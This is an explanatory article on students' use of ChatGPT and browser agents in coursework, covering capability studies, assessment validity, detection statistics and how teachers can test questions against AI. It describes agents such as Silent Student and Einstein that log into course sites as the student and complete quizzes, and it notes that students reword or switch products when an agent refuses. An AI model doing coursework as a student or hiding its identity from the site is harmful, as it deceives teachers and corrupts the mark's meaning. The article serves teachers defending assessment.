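# Detecting and deterring students' use of ChatGPT in assessed coursework, and designing questions that resist it

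## What students can now hand to AI, and what an assessment has to show

Coursework is the assessed work that students do outside an examination room: essays, problem sets, programming projects, lab reports, online quizzes and take-home exams. Most of it is unsupervised, so nobody can see which tools a student uses. Teachers tolerated this for a long time because a student who wanted someone else to do the work had to find that person and usually pay them. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in late 2022, removed most of that effort and cost. A student can paste a question into it, or into a competitor such as Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude, and get back work fit to hand in.

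Schools and universities have responded by rewriting questions so that AI answers them badly, supervising more assessment, setting rules, and checking submitted work for signs of AI use. Whether these measures are worth the effort depends on what the tools can do now, which changes every few months, and on what the people who rely on a mark need to learn from it.

### Language models and agents

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. During training, the program repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts it when the prediction is wrong. The trained model mostly holds patterns from the text and stores documents only incidentally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, gives the example of a model that has processed enough nineteenth-century Romantic poetry to produce new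 poems in the same style. The model answers a question by generating one fragment of text at a time, choosing each from the likely continuations. ChatGPT also has web access and links to other applications.

An AI agent is a language model that can also act. *Test-Driven, AI-Assisted Learning* (2026), a paper on replacing lectures with weekly tests, describes an agent as a program that wraps a model in a loop of tool use. The model picks an action, such as opening a page or running code, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. Agentic browsers such as Comet and Claude in Chrome do this with websites. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) points out that they often work inside sessions where the user has already logged in. On a university's course site, the agent then appears as the student.

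A chatbot, the simpler of these tools, can answer quiz questions about an assigned reading. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) describes reading quizzes from a software course at Carnegie Mellon University. One question gives a scenario and asks for a plausible data quality problem that relates to one of four "data cascades" in an assigned paper (a data cascade is a chain of problems that begins with poor data). Suppose the scenario is a phone app that recognises crop diseases from photographs. A student who pastes in the question will get, within seconds, something like this answer. The developers trained the app on sharp photographs in good light, but farmers will send dim ones taken through dusty lenses, and the app will misread them, perhaps for months before anyone notices. The answer will also identify this as the cascade about systems that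 prove brittle in the physical world, and it would earn the marks. Kästner tried such quizzes in about 2021 on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT's models, and its answers passed the marking rubric even though it had not been given the paper.

Some of ChatGPT's replies contain invented figures. Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, reproduce part of a project report that ChatGPT wrote for a control engineering course at the University of Illinois. In the report, a controller has "settling times of 2.3 seconds" and an overshoot of at most 4.2%. The researchers labelled these precise values as inventions, but a marker in a hurry could easily take them for real results.

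### What the tools can do at the end of 2026

AI tools can now attempt most ordinary written work with success. A committee of MIT faculty, students and staff concluded that AI gives credible answers to almost any written assignment in the university's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, science problems, mathematical proofs and programming (MIT, 2026). AFP's *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026) described the same situation across US universities in October. These are judgements rather than test scores, and "credible" covers a range of marks.

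*Lost in Historical Time?* (2026) had eight models write history essays from the Polish school-leaving examination, on three topics for each of three years, with three runs per topic. GPT-4o, the weakest of the eight, averaged between 13.3 and 13.7 points out of 15. GPT-5.4 averaged between 14.7 and 15, and the other recent models did about as well. The rubric can therefore no longer separate a strong pupil from a chatbot, though a full mark on it does not show that the model could write a good dissertation.

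The tools also read images, so a question that depends on a diagram gives little protection. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) reported in November on Silent Student, a service from a Wyoming start-up that costs between $11.99 and $49.99 a month. The student logs in to a school account through the app and selects a course, and the agent finds the assignments and enters the answers. On Canvas, a widely used course site, it can also write essays, and needs only the student's final approval to submit them. In the company's video, the agent reads a chemistry graph, works out the current through a resistor from a circuit diagram, and scores 8 out of 8 on a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds. The video is an advertisement, so it shows that the agent can do these tasks but not how often it gets them right.

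Students do not need a specialist service, though. SmarterArticles' *Six Words and a Login* (2026), a blog post about a New York Times investigation published in August, reports that ordinary agentic browsers now open a course site, watch the recorded lecture, take the quiz, draft the paper and post in the discussion forum. The newspaper's reporters asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write a student's paper, and none refused. The companies had also declined to make their agents identify themselves to course sites. The post also cites an analysis of US federal data showing that roughly 55% of higher education students were taking at least one online course in autumn 2024.

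Agents can run code as well as write it, which lets them find and fix their own mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested this on a standard examination in office software. An agent built on GPT-5.5 scored 68.8%, about 33 percentage points more than the same model answering in one go. The agent also had more tools, so the gain does not come from running code alone. The agent still scored far below the reference score of 95.5%, and it lost marks on fine details such as exact style names and colour values.

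Ability also varies between products. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested three browser agents in February 2026 by having each fill in an online survey ten times with minimal instructions. Perplexity's agent finished all ten attempts, Claude's finished five and Gemini's finished none. Results may differ on a quiz, and the products may have changed in the ten months since, so it would be unwise to design an assessment that relies on Gemini's agent failing.

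Open-ended projects used to be safer from AI than the rest of a course. In autumn 2024, Puthumanaillam and colleagues gave the free version of ChatGPT 115 pieces of work from the Illinois course. They mostly pasted in the question or a screenshot of it, and their most successful method added lecture notes. ChatGPT earned 82.24% overall, against a class average of 84.99%. It was about a point behind the class on homework, but on projects it scored 64.34% and the students 80.99%, because its code handled errors badly and its reports had little critical analysis. By September 2026, Kästner was writing that agents could do every assignment in the Carnegie Mellon course, where engineering judgement and teamwork are the main goals. The two courses differ, so comparing them doesn't measure AI's progress, but a teacher who still relies on the 2024 project gap should check whether it still exists.

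### What a mark has to show

Employers, licensing bodies and the teachers of the next course all read a mark as information about a person. Validity is the degree to which the mark shows that the student has the knowledge or skill in question. UNSW's *Valid assessment is a plausible argument not an absolute* traces the modern idea to the measurement theorists Messick and Kane, who tied validity to the interpretation of a result. On this view, judging validity means stating what conclusion the mark is meant to support and asking how good the argument for that conclusion is, so it makes little sense to call exams valid and essays invalid in general. An unsupervised essay may be good evidence that a student needs help with structure but poor evidence that the student can write without assistance.

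The argument fails in the case of a midterm exam at Brown University. Svrluga (2026), in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating*, reports that Roberto Serrano let students in an advanced mathematical economics class take the exam home for the first time. The average was 96, and nearly half the class scored 100. In earlier years the average had ranged from the 60s to the 80s. Serrano saw no plausible explanation other than massive cheating. The new format alone might have raised marks somewhat, since students at home have more time and can use their notes. But when Serrano and the teaching assistants ran the exam through ChatGPT, it solved one problem in an odd, roundabout way that numerous students had also used.

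Whatever the exact share of cheats, the exam had nearly stopped working as a measurement, because its scores could not separate the best students from those who had learned little. It was also unfair, because someone who worked alone and scored 80, a good mark in other years, would have finished well below the average.

*Validity matters more than cheating* argues that cheating, which people tend to discuss as a matter of unfairness, should be treated as one part of the wider question of validity and dealt with without moralising. One practical advantage of this view is that countermeasures, like cheating, are judged by their effect on validity. Ofqual's *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), advice from England's exams regulator, gives an example: if the organisers of a research skills assessment cut off the internet to keep AI out, students can no longer show the full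 range of those skills.

### Permitted help, undeclared help and substitution

One of the sample rules that Queen's University in Canada offers its instructors allows students to use ChatGPT as long as they cite it. Under that rule, a student who asks ChatGPT to explain a theorem, then solves the problem alone and cites the conversation, has had permitted help. OpenAI's *Learning never stops* (2026) promotes this kind of use, for guidance, feedback and practice. A student who has ChatGPT rewrite the discussion section of a lab report without saying so has had undeclared help, though the experiment and the calculations may still be the student's own. Silent Student sells full substitution, in which the agent does the assignment and the student, at most, approves it.

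Queen's University treats handing coursework to an AI agent as contract cheating, the established offence of getting a third party to do one's work. The ban applies even in courses that permit generative AI, and the university's *Designing Your Course AI Use Statement* supplies wording that tells students so. The university reasons that a chatbot user, unlike an agent user, still makes some decisions, such as what to ask, how to revise and what to submit. That is true of many students, but one who pastes in the question and submits the reply unread has decided almost nothing, and has substituted AI's work for their own as fully as a student who used an agent.

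Allowing AI resolves the issue of fairness between students, but not the problem of measuring what they understand. Kästner lets students use AI without citing it everywhere except in exams, so using it on an assignment breaks no rule. The course still dropped written reflections, because students could delegate them entirely to AI and the answers no longer showed what anyone understood.

### Why AI-written text is different evidence from copied text

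When a student copies a paragraph from a website or a classmate, the original still exists. A similarity checker, which measures how closely one text matches others, can find it, and the marker, the student or an appeals panel can then compare the two. The match may have an innocent explanation, such as a quotation with a missing reference, but everyone can see that the words are the same.

An AI model composes a new reply to each request, so its text normally has no original to find. When Puthumanaillam and colleagues put every question to ChatGPT three times, the wording varied between runs but the marks hardly changed. Two classmates can therefore paste in the same question and hand in answers with the same ideas but few sentences in common. The paper cites earlier research by Weber-Wulff and others suggesting that traditional plagiarism tools are largely ineffective against AI-written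 text.

The remaining evidence is indirect. Software can estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a passage. A marker may notice an invented figure, or a strange method that several students share, as happened at Brown. Serrano's comparison is persuasive evidence about the class because so many students had the same roundabout solution, but it is much weaker evidence against any one student, who could have reached that solution alone or picked it up from a friend.

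AI agents leave few traces of their own. CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), guidance for California's community colleges, warns that they log in with the student's own credentials and can appear to the site as an ordinary browser such as Chrome. Queen's University expects that most instructors in most courses will be unable to identify unauthorised agent use afterwards.

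### Preventing, discouraging and proving

An institution can aim to do any of three things about AI use. It can prevent it by keeping the tools out of students' reach, as in a supervised exam on paper. It can discourage it by changing students' reasons for using the tools, while leaving them available. Or it can try to prove that a particular student broke a rule, with evidence that would stand up on appeal.

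Detecting AI use, deterring it and teaching well conflict more often than policy writers admit. Kästner notes that research on teaching favours frequent small assessments with feedback over a few large ones, but that AI pushes the course towards exams. Instructors told MIT's committee that policing AI use was harming their relationship with students, and students said they feared false accusation. Both make it harder to discourage cheating through trust. A secret check can catch students but can't deter them until they learn of it, and then it catches fewer.

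Anyone who wants to prove AI use, or decide which essays to look at again, needs three numbers. The base rate is the share of all submitted work that is AI-written. The detection rate is the share of AI-written work that a check flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of human-written work that it flags. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 essays, with a base rate of 10%, a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

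| | Submitted | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Human-written | 900 | 18 | 882 |
| Total | 1,000 | 98 | 902 |

Of the 98 flagged essays, 18 are human-written, or nearly one in five, so a false-positive rate of 2% does not make a flag 98% certain. In general, the human-written share of the flagged work is *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *db*], where *b* is the base rate (the share of all essays that are AI-written), *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the false-positive rate. This share depends heavily on the base rate, which is the number a teacher is least likely to know, since surveys of students give only a rough idea of it. If only 2% of the essays were AI-written, the same check would flag 16 of those and about 20 that students had written themselves.

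## Testing questions against AI: code-plus-concept items and other question types

Teachers have looked for AI-resistant questions, which AI tools tend to answer badly. If the tools got a question wrong every time, students would gain nothing by using them on it, and nobody would need to supervise the work or check it afterwards. Test results apply only to the tools available at the time, because a newer tool may answer the same question well.

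Code-plus-concept questions, which ask for program code and an explanation of the idea behind it, were an early candidate for resisting AI. Students who copy code without understanding it often struggle to explain it, and in early 2023 ChatGPT also seemed to explain code poorly.

### A test of 31 textbook questions in 2023

In *ChatGPT and Software Testing Education*, Jalil, Rafi and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 31 questions from the first five chapters of a textbook that George Mason University uses in its software testing courses. They used every exercise with a published student solution except nine that a text-only chatbot could not do. Six of the questions asked only for code, nine only for an explanation of a concept, and sixteen for both.

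Of the 31 questions, 27 were parts of six longer questions and four stood alone. The researchers put each of the 27 parts to ChatGPT in a new conversation. They also put all the parts of each long question to it one after another in a single conversation, so that it could draw on the program and its own earlier replies. They ran everything three times. Two of the researchers independently marked each answer and its explanation as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and a third helped settle disagreements.

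ChatGPT gave correct answers 49.4% of the time when asked the parts together and 34.6% when asked them separately, probably because once it has found the fault in a program, it can use that finding in the later parts. A student doing homework has the whole question sheet and will probably paste in all of it, so the higher figure is more realistic.

For three of the 31 questions (9.7%), ChatGPT's answer was correct in one run but not in another. Its stated confidence was little help in judging which answers to trust, since about half of those it described as "highly confident" were wrong.

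ChatGPT gave a fully correct answer and explanation for 83.3% of the code questions, 55.6% of the concept questions and 31.3% of the questions that combined the two. Jalil and colleagues suggested that teachers could help prevent cheating by using the settings in which ChatGPT performed poorly, especially where students need internet access.

### Why the comparison is weak

The three percentages match 5 of 6, 5 of 9 and 5 of 16 correct, for a total of 15, the number of fully correct replies the paper gives for each run. With so few questions, one more mistake on a code question would have cut the top figure from 83% to 67%.

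If code questions and combined questions were equally hard for ChatGPT, a split at least as lopsided as 5 of 6 against 5 of 16 would turn up by chance about one time in eighteen (Fisher's exact test, two-sided p ≈ 0.056). The difference narrowly misses statistical significance at the usual threshold of 0.05.

Even this result overstates the evidence, because the test assumes that the questions are independent. All sixteen combined questions come from four long ones, each about a single faulty program. If ChatGPT picks the wrong fault at the start, it will probably get the following parts wrong too, so the evidence is closer to four observations than to sixteen. Four of the six code questions also belong to one long question.

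A bigger problem is that the question types also differ in topic. The four long questions all depend on the textbook's distinction between a fault (a defect in the code), an error (a wrong internal state while the program runs) and a failure (wrong behaviour that someone outside can see). The code-only questions come from other chapters. ChatGPT may have done badly on the combined questions because of their topic rather than their type, and the study's results don't show which.

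The paper itself gives some support for the topic explanation. In the 13 wrong answers from the first run, the researchers found that ChatGPT often seemed to lack the definitions of the three terms. They had not given it the chapters, and "error" has other meanings in software engineering, including a programmer's mistake. A fairer test would take a set of programs on one topic and ask about each in three versions: code only, concept only, and both.

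### The oddOrPos question

In one of the combined questions, a small change could turn a wrong answer into a right one. A short Java method, oddOrPos, should count the numbers in a list that are odd or positive. For the list −3, −2, 0, 1, 4 the correct count is 3, but the method returns 2. It identifies odd numbers by checking whether division by 2 leaves a remainder of 1. In Java, dividing −3 by 2 leaves −1, so the method misses negative odd numbers. Students have to explain the fault and propose a change to the code.

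ChatGPT wrongly replied that the method needed a check for a missing list (a "null check"). The researchers then added a sentence to the question saying that the fault had nothing to do with a null check. This time ChatGPT explained the problem with negative odd numbers and gave a correct fix, which was to check that the remainder is not 0.

The added sentence ruled out one wrong answer without giving away the right one. A student could have written it after running the method on the list in the question, since the method finishes normally and returns 2. An AI agent that can run code could find this out without the student. The researchers tried this on only one of the 13 wrong answers, chosen at random, so the result doesn't show how many of the others a hint would have fixed.

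A later part of the same question asks for a test that produces an error but no failure, or a reason why there is none. ChatGPT correctly replied that no such test exists, but the reason it gave, a crash from a missing list, had nothing to do with the actual fault. Anyone marking only the answer would have given it credit. Six of the 93 replies had a correct answer with an incorrect explanation. Asking for explanations is therefore good practice for marking, whether or not it stops students from using AI.

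### What other courses found

Programming assignments were almost no obstacle to ChatGPT even in 2023. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?*, Wang, Akins and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT 3.5 the coursework from three computing courses at the University of British Columbia, along with the materials students would normally receive, such as starter code and sample output. They also allowed non-technical follow-up questions when a reply was unsatisfactory. In the first programming course, ChatGPT earned 100% on eight of nine assignments and 83% on the other, because that one required screenshots of the debugging process. In the second course, it earned 100% on eight assignments and 96% on the ninth.

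The database course, for more advanced students, had ten assignments. ChatGPT scored between 85% and 100% on eight of them, including a final project, and 0% on the two that required diagrams of a database's structure. It also scored 28.5 out of 30 on the first midterm exam but only 17 on the second, where diagrams carried 10 of the marks. (The researchers also tried to detect the AI-written code, with mixed success.)

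*AI-assisted Learning for Electronic Engineering Courses in High Education* (Nguyen Ngoc, Tran and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern in a circuit design course. Two former students put 24 questions to ChatGPT. It did well on theory but failed on questions that needed a graphical answer. Results on longer programming tasks were mixed. One student had working code after 14 attempts, but another task still had no working solution after 12.

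The diagram questions in these results resisted ChatGPT because it handled only text at the time, which had little to do with how much thought a diagram takes. A teacher reading the results in 2023 might reasonably have moved marks from code to diagrams, but doing so would give less protection now. Current tools read images, and a student can ask for a database diagram in a text notation such as PlantUML and use free software to turn it into a picture.

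In the largest early study, *Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?*, Borges, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) collected 5,579 questions from 50 courses at EPFL, the Swiss technical university in Lausanne. The questions came from real exams, assignments and exercise sessions, and covered physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and other subjects as well as computing. About three-fifths were multiple choice and the rest needed a written answer. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, which was then free, and GPT-4, which needed a subscription, phrasing each request in eight ways. Some requests gave only the question, while others told the model to reason step by step, or to criticise its first answer and try again.

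GPT-4 answered 65.8% of the questions correctly when the researchers took the most common of its eight answers, and GPT-3.5 answered 52.2%. A student could pick the most common answer without knowing the subject. At least one of GPT-4's eight answers was correct for 85.1% of the questions, so a student who could recognise a good answer but not produce one might have scored much higher than 65.8%.

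The EPFL figures may overstate or understate how well AI can answer coursework questions. The researchers left out projects and any question with a diagram or graph, and about 57% of the material they first collected did not qualify for the final set. This probably raised the models' scores. But a student could spend longer on a single question and go back and forth with the chatbot, which the researchers did not try.

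GPT-4 was weakest on multi-step mathematical derivations, and students did quite well on some of these problems. By spring 2025 this kind of gap was closing. In *Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025) gave a university thermodynamics exam to o3, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. It scored higher than all 90 students who sat the exam, of whom 58% failed and one earned an A.

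Requiring written answers does little to keep AI from scoring well in professional exams either. *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025) tested recent models on the three levels of a qualification for financial analysts. On the third level, GPT-5 scored nearly the same on multiple-choice questions (73.5%) as on those that required a written response (71.8%). Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 92.0% on written responses, up from 82.8% for the previous version.

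*Can Language Models Pass Software Testing Certification Exams?* (Ul Haq and Cabot, 2026) is the closest recent match in subject to the George Mason study. Ul Haq and Cabot gave 60 models 1,171 multiple-choice questions from the sample exams of an international certification board for software testers. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, answered 87% of them correctly. Because the exams are public, the training data may have included some of the questions, so the researchers also retested the top two models on altered versions of questions they had answered correctly, for example with words replaced by synonyms or the options reordered. The two models still answered 93.6% and 91.5% of the altered versions correctly, which suggests that memorization explains only a small part of the scores.

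Only 15 questions were answered incorrectly by all 60 models, and several of those look like poor questions. One asks for an example of a "typical" input device for games and offers a microphone, a steering wheel, a touch screen and a joystick. The official answer is the touch screen, but many people who know the subject well would choose the joystick. Most of the 15 asked for the "best" option where more than one was defensible, and Ul Haq and Cabot recommend rewriting such questions to remove the ambiguity. A teacher who searches for questions that AI gets wrong will tend to collect ones like these, which are unfair to students.

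### Whether combined questions still have an advantage

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the 31 textbook questions on a newer model, so it is unclear exactly how well today's models would do on the sixteen combined ones. The certification exams are only a partial substitute because they are multiple choice and require no code.

Still, both weaknesses that Jalil and colleagues identified have shrunk. ChatGPT lacked the relevant definitions in 2023, but the best model in 2026 answered 98% of the recall questions in the certification exams, and a student can also upload the chapter. ChatGPT also guessed incorrectly at what was wrong with a program, but an agent can now run the program and find out. Kästner's experience with agents at Carnegie Mellon suggests the same.

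A teacher should therefore assume that combining code and concepts gives no protection, unless testing the actual question shows otherwise. Such questions are still worth setting because they reveal students who can produce a program but misunderstand it, and they give the teacher something specific to ask about in a later conversation.

### Bloom's taxonomy and "higher-order" questions

Much of the advice on AI-resistant assessment is to set questions from the upper levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of learning objectives from 1956. The revised version has six levels: remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate and create. Akbar (2025), for instance, argues in *Beyond Detection* that analysis, evaluation and creation resist AI better than recall and summary. The paper also describes a web tool that uses GPT-3.5 Turbo and measures of text similarity to estimate how easily AI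 could complete a task. GPT-3.5 was already the weaker of the two models in the EPFL study, so the tool may badly understate what current models can do.

The claim is partly true. Two learning scientists sorted 207 of the EPFL questions by level, and GPT-4 did better on the lower levels than on application and analysis. In the certification exams, the best score at each level fell from 98% on recall to 89% on understanding, about 85% on application and 82% on analysis. But a student who scored 82% would still pass comfortably, because the pass mark for those exams is 65%.

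The certification study did not include the essay questions that test the top two levels. Other evidence on those levels is mixed. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (2026) found that design questions, which ask for something new, were the hardest type for every model. Yet the leading models failed less than 1% of all questions, and GPT-5's average score was only 1.4% lower on graduate questions than on undergraduate ones. Recent models also earned close to full marks on the history essays from the Polish school-leaving exam, which require an argument.

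AI has done less well on business cases, in which students read about a company's situation and recommend what it should do. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) compared AI answers with solutions that experts had written for instructors. Even the leading systems met every marking criterion on fewer than half of the questions. A very good student can therefore still stand out, but a weak student could pass by using AI, because an answer can miss one criterion and still earn most of the marks, and few questions were too hard for every model.

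People also disagree about which level a question belongs to. The two specialists in the EPFL study chose the same level for only 51% of the questions, though they were within one level of each other for 84%. One question, about when an operating system called JOS acquires a certain lock, could count as "remember", because the lectures give the answer, or as "understand", because the wrong options test how well the student has followed the lectures. If specialists disagree this often, the label is a poor guide to how well AI will answer the question.

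Raising the level of a question usually makes it harder for students as well. At EPFL, GPT-4 tended to do well on the same questions as students, so harder questions would have hurt weaker students who worked alone more than those who used AI. But the relationship varies between courses. *From Evaluated Models to Evaluation Aids* (2026) compared AI and student results on programming exams and found almost no correlation in an introductory course, so a teacher can't work out from AI's results how hard a question will be for beginners.

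The taxonomy is more useful for deciding where AI use would spoil an assessment. *The Impact of AI on Educational Assessment* (2025) argues that a graded assessment of what students remember or understand has to exclude AI, but that at the level of application, whether to exclude it may depend on the subject. On this approach, a teacher who needs to know whether students remember the basic facts keeps the recall questions and changes the conditions so that students can't use AI to answer them.

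### How to test one's own questions

Published results cover other people's questions and usually older models, so the only way to know whether AI can answer a particular question is to give it to AI. For a short question, this takes an afternoon at most.

An examiner testing a question against AI can start by writing the marking scheme and deciding what result would count as failure. "AI gets it wrong" is too vague for anything longer than a multiple-choice question. A workable standard might be that the AI's answer scores below the pass mark, or below the average for students who did the work themselves.

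The next step is to choose the tools, which should include the free version of ChatGPT, the strongest model available to students by monthly subscription, and an agent that can run code and open files. The agent is included because the same model can do much better with tools than without them, as it did in the office-software exam. Products from more than one company are also worth trying. In the business-case study, choosing the best answer from several models gave a much higher score than the best single model. Exam questions that students have not yet seen should be tested in an account that does not allow the provider to train on what users enter.

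Testing a question is more realistic when the tool has everything that students will have: the full question sheet with all its parts, the lecture slides, the relevant textbook chapter, any starter code or data, and the marking criteria if students receive them. Leaving these out makes a question look safer than it is. Asking parts separately lowered ChatGPT's score by almost 15 percentage points in the George Mason study, and adding lecture notes worked best in the Illinois course.

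*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) recommends testing an assignment against AI before releasing it. The first attempt should simply give the AI the assignment and ask for a good result. If that fails, the next attempts should use follow-ups that need no knowledge of the subject, such as "check this against the marking criteria" or "run the code on the example and fix any problems". Testing can stop once a prompt has to point out a particular weakness and explain why a change might help, because writing such a prompt requires understanding a good deal of the material. The paper does not count success with such prompts as a failure of the assignment.

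It helps to run each attempt several times, in a new conversation each time. Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) used ten runs per question in *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* to measure how well different models did on Python and game theory assignments. Ten runs is a reasonable number, but it leaves considerable uncertainty. If AI fails all ten, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is still 26%, because an AI with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05). For *n* runs that all fail, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

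| Runs, all of them failures | Success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

If the success rate were 26% and 40 students each pasted in the question once, about ten would get a correct answer. The bound also applies only to the tool and wording the teacher used. Because students will not all ask in the same way, it is usually better to spread thirty runs over three tools or three kinds of prompt than to repeat one prompt thirty times.

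Whoever marks the results should not know which answers came from AI. At EPFL, 28 members of the teaching staff marked answers they knew were from AI, without knowing which model or prompt had produced them. A teacher can hide the source as well by mixing the AI answers with anonymous student answers from an earlier year, all in the same format. This guards against marking AI too harshly or too generously, and shows how students did on the same question.

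Comparing AI's scores with students' scores helps show whether a question resists AI. If last year's students averaged 12 on a 20-mark question and the ten AI answers score between 14 and 19, the question offers no protection against AI use. If AI averages 5 on another question and students average 6, most students fail it too, and the question may be unclear or too hard. A question is useful when AI scores low and students who have studied score well, which is probably the rarest of the three results.

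GPT-4 did not mark answers well enough in the EPFL study to take over the marking when there are many questions to test. Its average marks were close to those of the human markers, but it agreed with their grades on fewer than half of the individual answers. In the software engineering course, under one of the prompting methods, GPT-4 gave its own answers an average of 85.9%, while staff gave them 62.2%. According to *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026), the stronger commercial models now mark some computer science exams about as reliably as human markers. The paper also found that the ranking of models changed from one exam to another, and it advises checking an AI marker on the exam in question. Marking 20 or 30 answers by hand and comparing the results is enough to reveal a large bias.

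The test is worth repeating each term, shortly before the question goes out, because AI may perfectly answer in September a question it failed in January. It also helps to keep the dates, the model names and the prompts, since having the prompts makes a retest much less work than the original test.

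## Questions that depend on course context, private material or the internet

Teachers who can't find a type of question that AI answers badly can instead ask about something it can't access, such as last Tuesday's seminar, an unpublished letter or a machine in the lab. Whether this works depends on what the tool can access rather than how well it reasons, and that access has changed a great deal since 2023.

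### Nine exercises that ChatGPT could not attempt

Jalil and colleagues began with 40 textbook exercises and dropped nine before testing, because ChatGPT could produce only text. They give three examples: a screen printout of running code, a project that the student has to fetch from the internet, and a continuous-integration server to set up. (Such a server rebuilds a program and reruns its tests whenever someone changes the code.)

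ChatGPT could not provide a screenshot because it had not run any code and could not produce images. It could not download the project because it had no internet access. It could describe how to set up a server, but could not carry out the steps on a real machine and check the result of each. A student could easily make up for some of these limits, for instance by running ChatGPT's code and taking the screenshot. ChatGPT could not complete the nine exercises alone, but nobody tested whether the exercises stopped students from using it.

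Agents have closed most of the gap. ComPADRE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a set of slides from a physics education library, describes browser assistants that collect screenshots as they work through a website. An agent that can open pages and run code can routinely download a project and run it. The evidence that agents can use the server is less direct. Agents could do every assignment in Kästner's course, which focuses on deploying and maintaining machine-learning software, and that work typically involves continuous integration. No published test of agents seems to cover the nine exercises themselves. An agent also needs an account and permission to act, so it could not use a server that students can reach only from a lab machine.

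Jalil and colleagues thought that questions requiring internet access might help prevent cheating. A spring 2025 assignment from Colin Rundel's course STA 323, reproduced in slides on Speaker Deck, is a carefully designed example. Students collect data from live websites to test a comedian's joke that "La Quinta", the name of a hotel chain, is Spanish for "next to Denny's". An old blog post does this in Python, but its method no longer works because both companies' websites have changed so much. A chatbot that had learned the old code and couldn't see the new sites would fail. An agent can open the current pages, see how Denny's arranges its list of restaurants, and rewrite the code until it runs. It could also use the course's automatic check, which gave students feedback on whether their work was reproducible.

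### Agents inside the course site

An agent that has logged in to a course already has access to much of its context. In *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, Mills describes trying the student mode of Perplexity's Comet browser in a free Canvas account, where it went straight into completing quizzes. SmarterArticles, drawing on the New York Times investigation, says the instruction "Log in and complete my quiz" is enough. The same post cites Phil Hill's finding that 26.5% of US students, and 40.5% of graduate students, were studying entirely at a distance in autumn 2024. These students may have no seminar room or laboratory where they work without access to an agent.

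Einstein, an agent released in February 2026, was sold as a service that would log in to Canvas and do a student's classwork, according to 404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework*. An Inside Higher Ed article, excerpted in the UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in Wind Part 272* (2026), adds that Einstein kept working while students were asleep. Its maker took the website down after Instructure, which owns Canvas, sent a cease-and-desist letter.

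The letter removed one product, but by the autumn Silent Student was recruiting customers for a very similar one, on Google Classroom as well as Canvas. Marc Watkins of the University of Mississippi, quoted in The Korea Daily, warned that anyone can now build a cheating tool with AI. Silent Student's terms allow it to close professors' and teaching assistants' accounts, so teachers can't count on being able to test questions with it.

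Some general-purpose agents refuse such work on ethical grounds, but not reliably. In the survey experiment reported in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, instructions meant to help the agents evade detection made them less likely to continue, with Claude finishing three attempts and Perplexity two. If an agent refuses, a student can reword the request or try another product.

CVC lists viewing course materials among the things agents can do once logged in. These materials could include the slides, the recorded lectures, the discussion forum, and the student's earlier assignments with the teacher's comments. A question that depends on them may defeat a student who pastes only the question into a chatbot, but it gives little protection against an agent that can access the materials itself.

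### Class discussions, recent sources and images

Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, separates design changes that add temporary friction from those that provide assurance. Friction makes AI more laborious to use while the tools have a particular limitation. Assurance gives the marker good reason to believe that the student has the ability the mark represents. Most of the usual advice on context adds friction, and some of it is still online even though the limitation it relied on is gone.

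A question about a class discussion relies on the AI not knowing what was said. Dominican University's *Productively Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Classroom*, a library guide apparently from 2023, mentions assignments that ChatGPT seemed to handle well until they included a phrase such as "Based upon the case described during the guest lecture on February 21st". According to the guide, giving ChatGPT all the missing information would take students too long. Now a student can upload the slides, a transcript or a photograph of notes in under a minute.

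The class discussion may also draw on AI more than the teacher assumes. Kästner has seen many groups of students give their in-class discussion questions to a model. A question that refers to something said in class still gives some protection if nobody recorded the session and the slides don't cover the point. A student then needs to have attended or to know someone who did, though AI can write the answer once it has the notes.

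Questions about recent sources used to resist ChatGPT because its first version had no training data from after September 2021. The Dominican guide noted that rival tools could search the web, and ChatGPT now can too, so recency alone no longer helps. Unpublished sources work better, but someone can photograph them for an AI to read. Even if an archive forbids photography, a student can type out the relevant passage. AI may also be able to answer without the source, as Kästner's reading quizzes showed.

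Research tasks that draw on many such sources have also become less safe. In *No More Muddling Through* (August 2026), the historian Mark Humphries judges that AI can now replicate human research processes from end to end, and calls this a reality "whether we like it or not". This is one specialist's assessment, and it concerns the most capable tools rather than those a typical student uses.

The *Faculty Checklist to Determine if Content is "AI-Proof"* from AACOM, an association of medical colleges, still has faculty check whether an assignment refers to local or recent course materials, on the grounds that AI tools generally lack access to class discussions, guest talks and unpublished documents. But a chatbot does have access to a document if the student attaches it.

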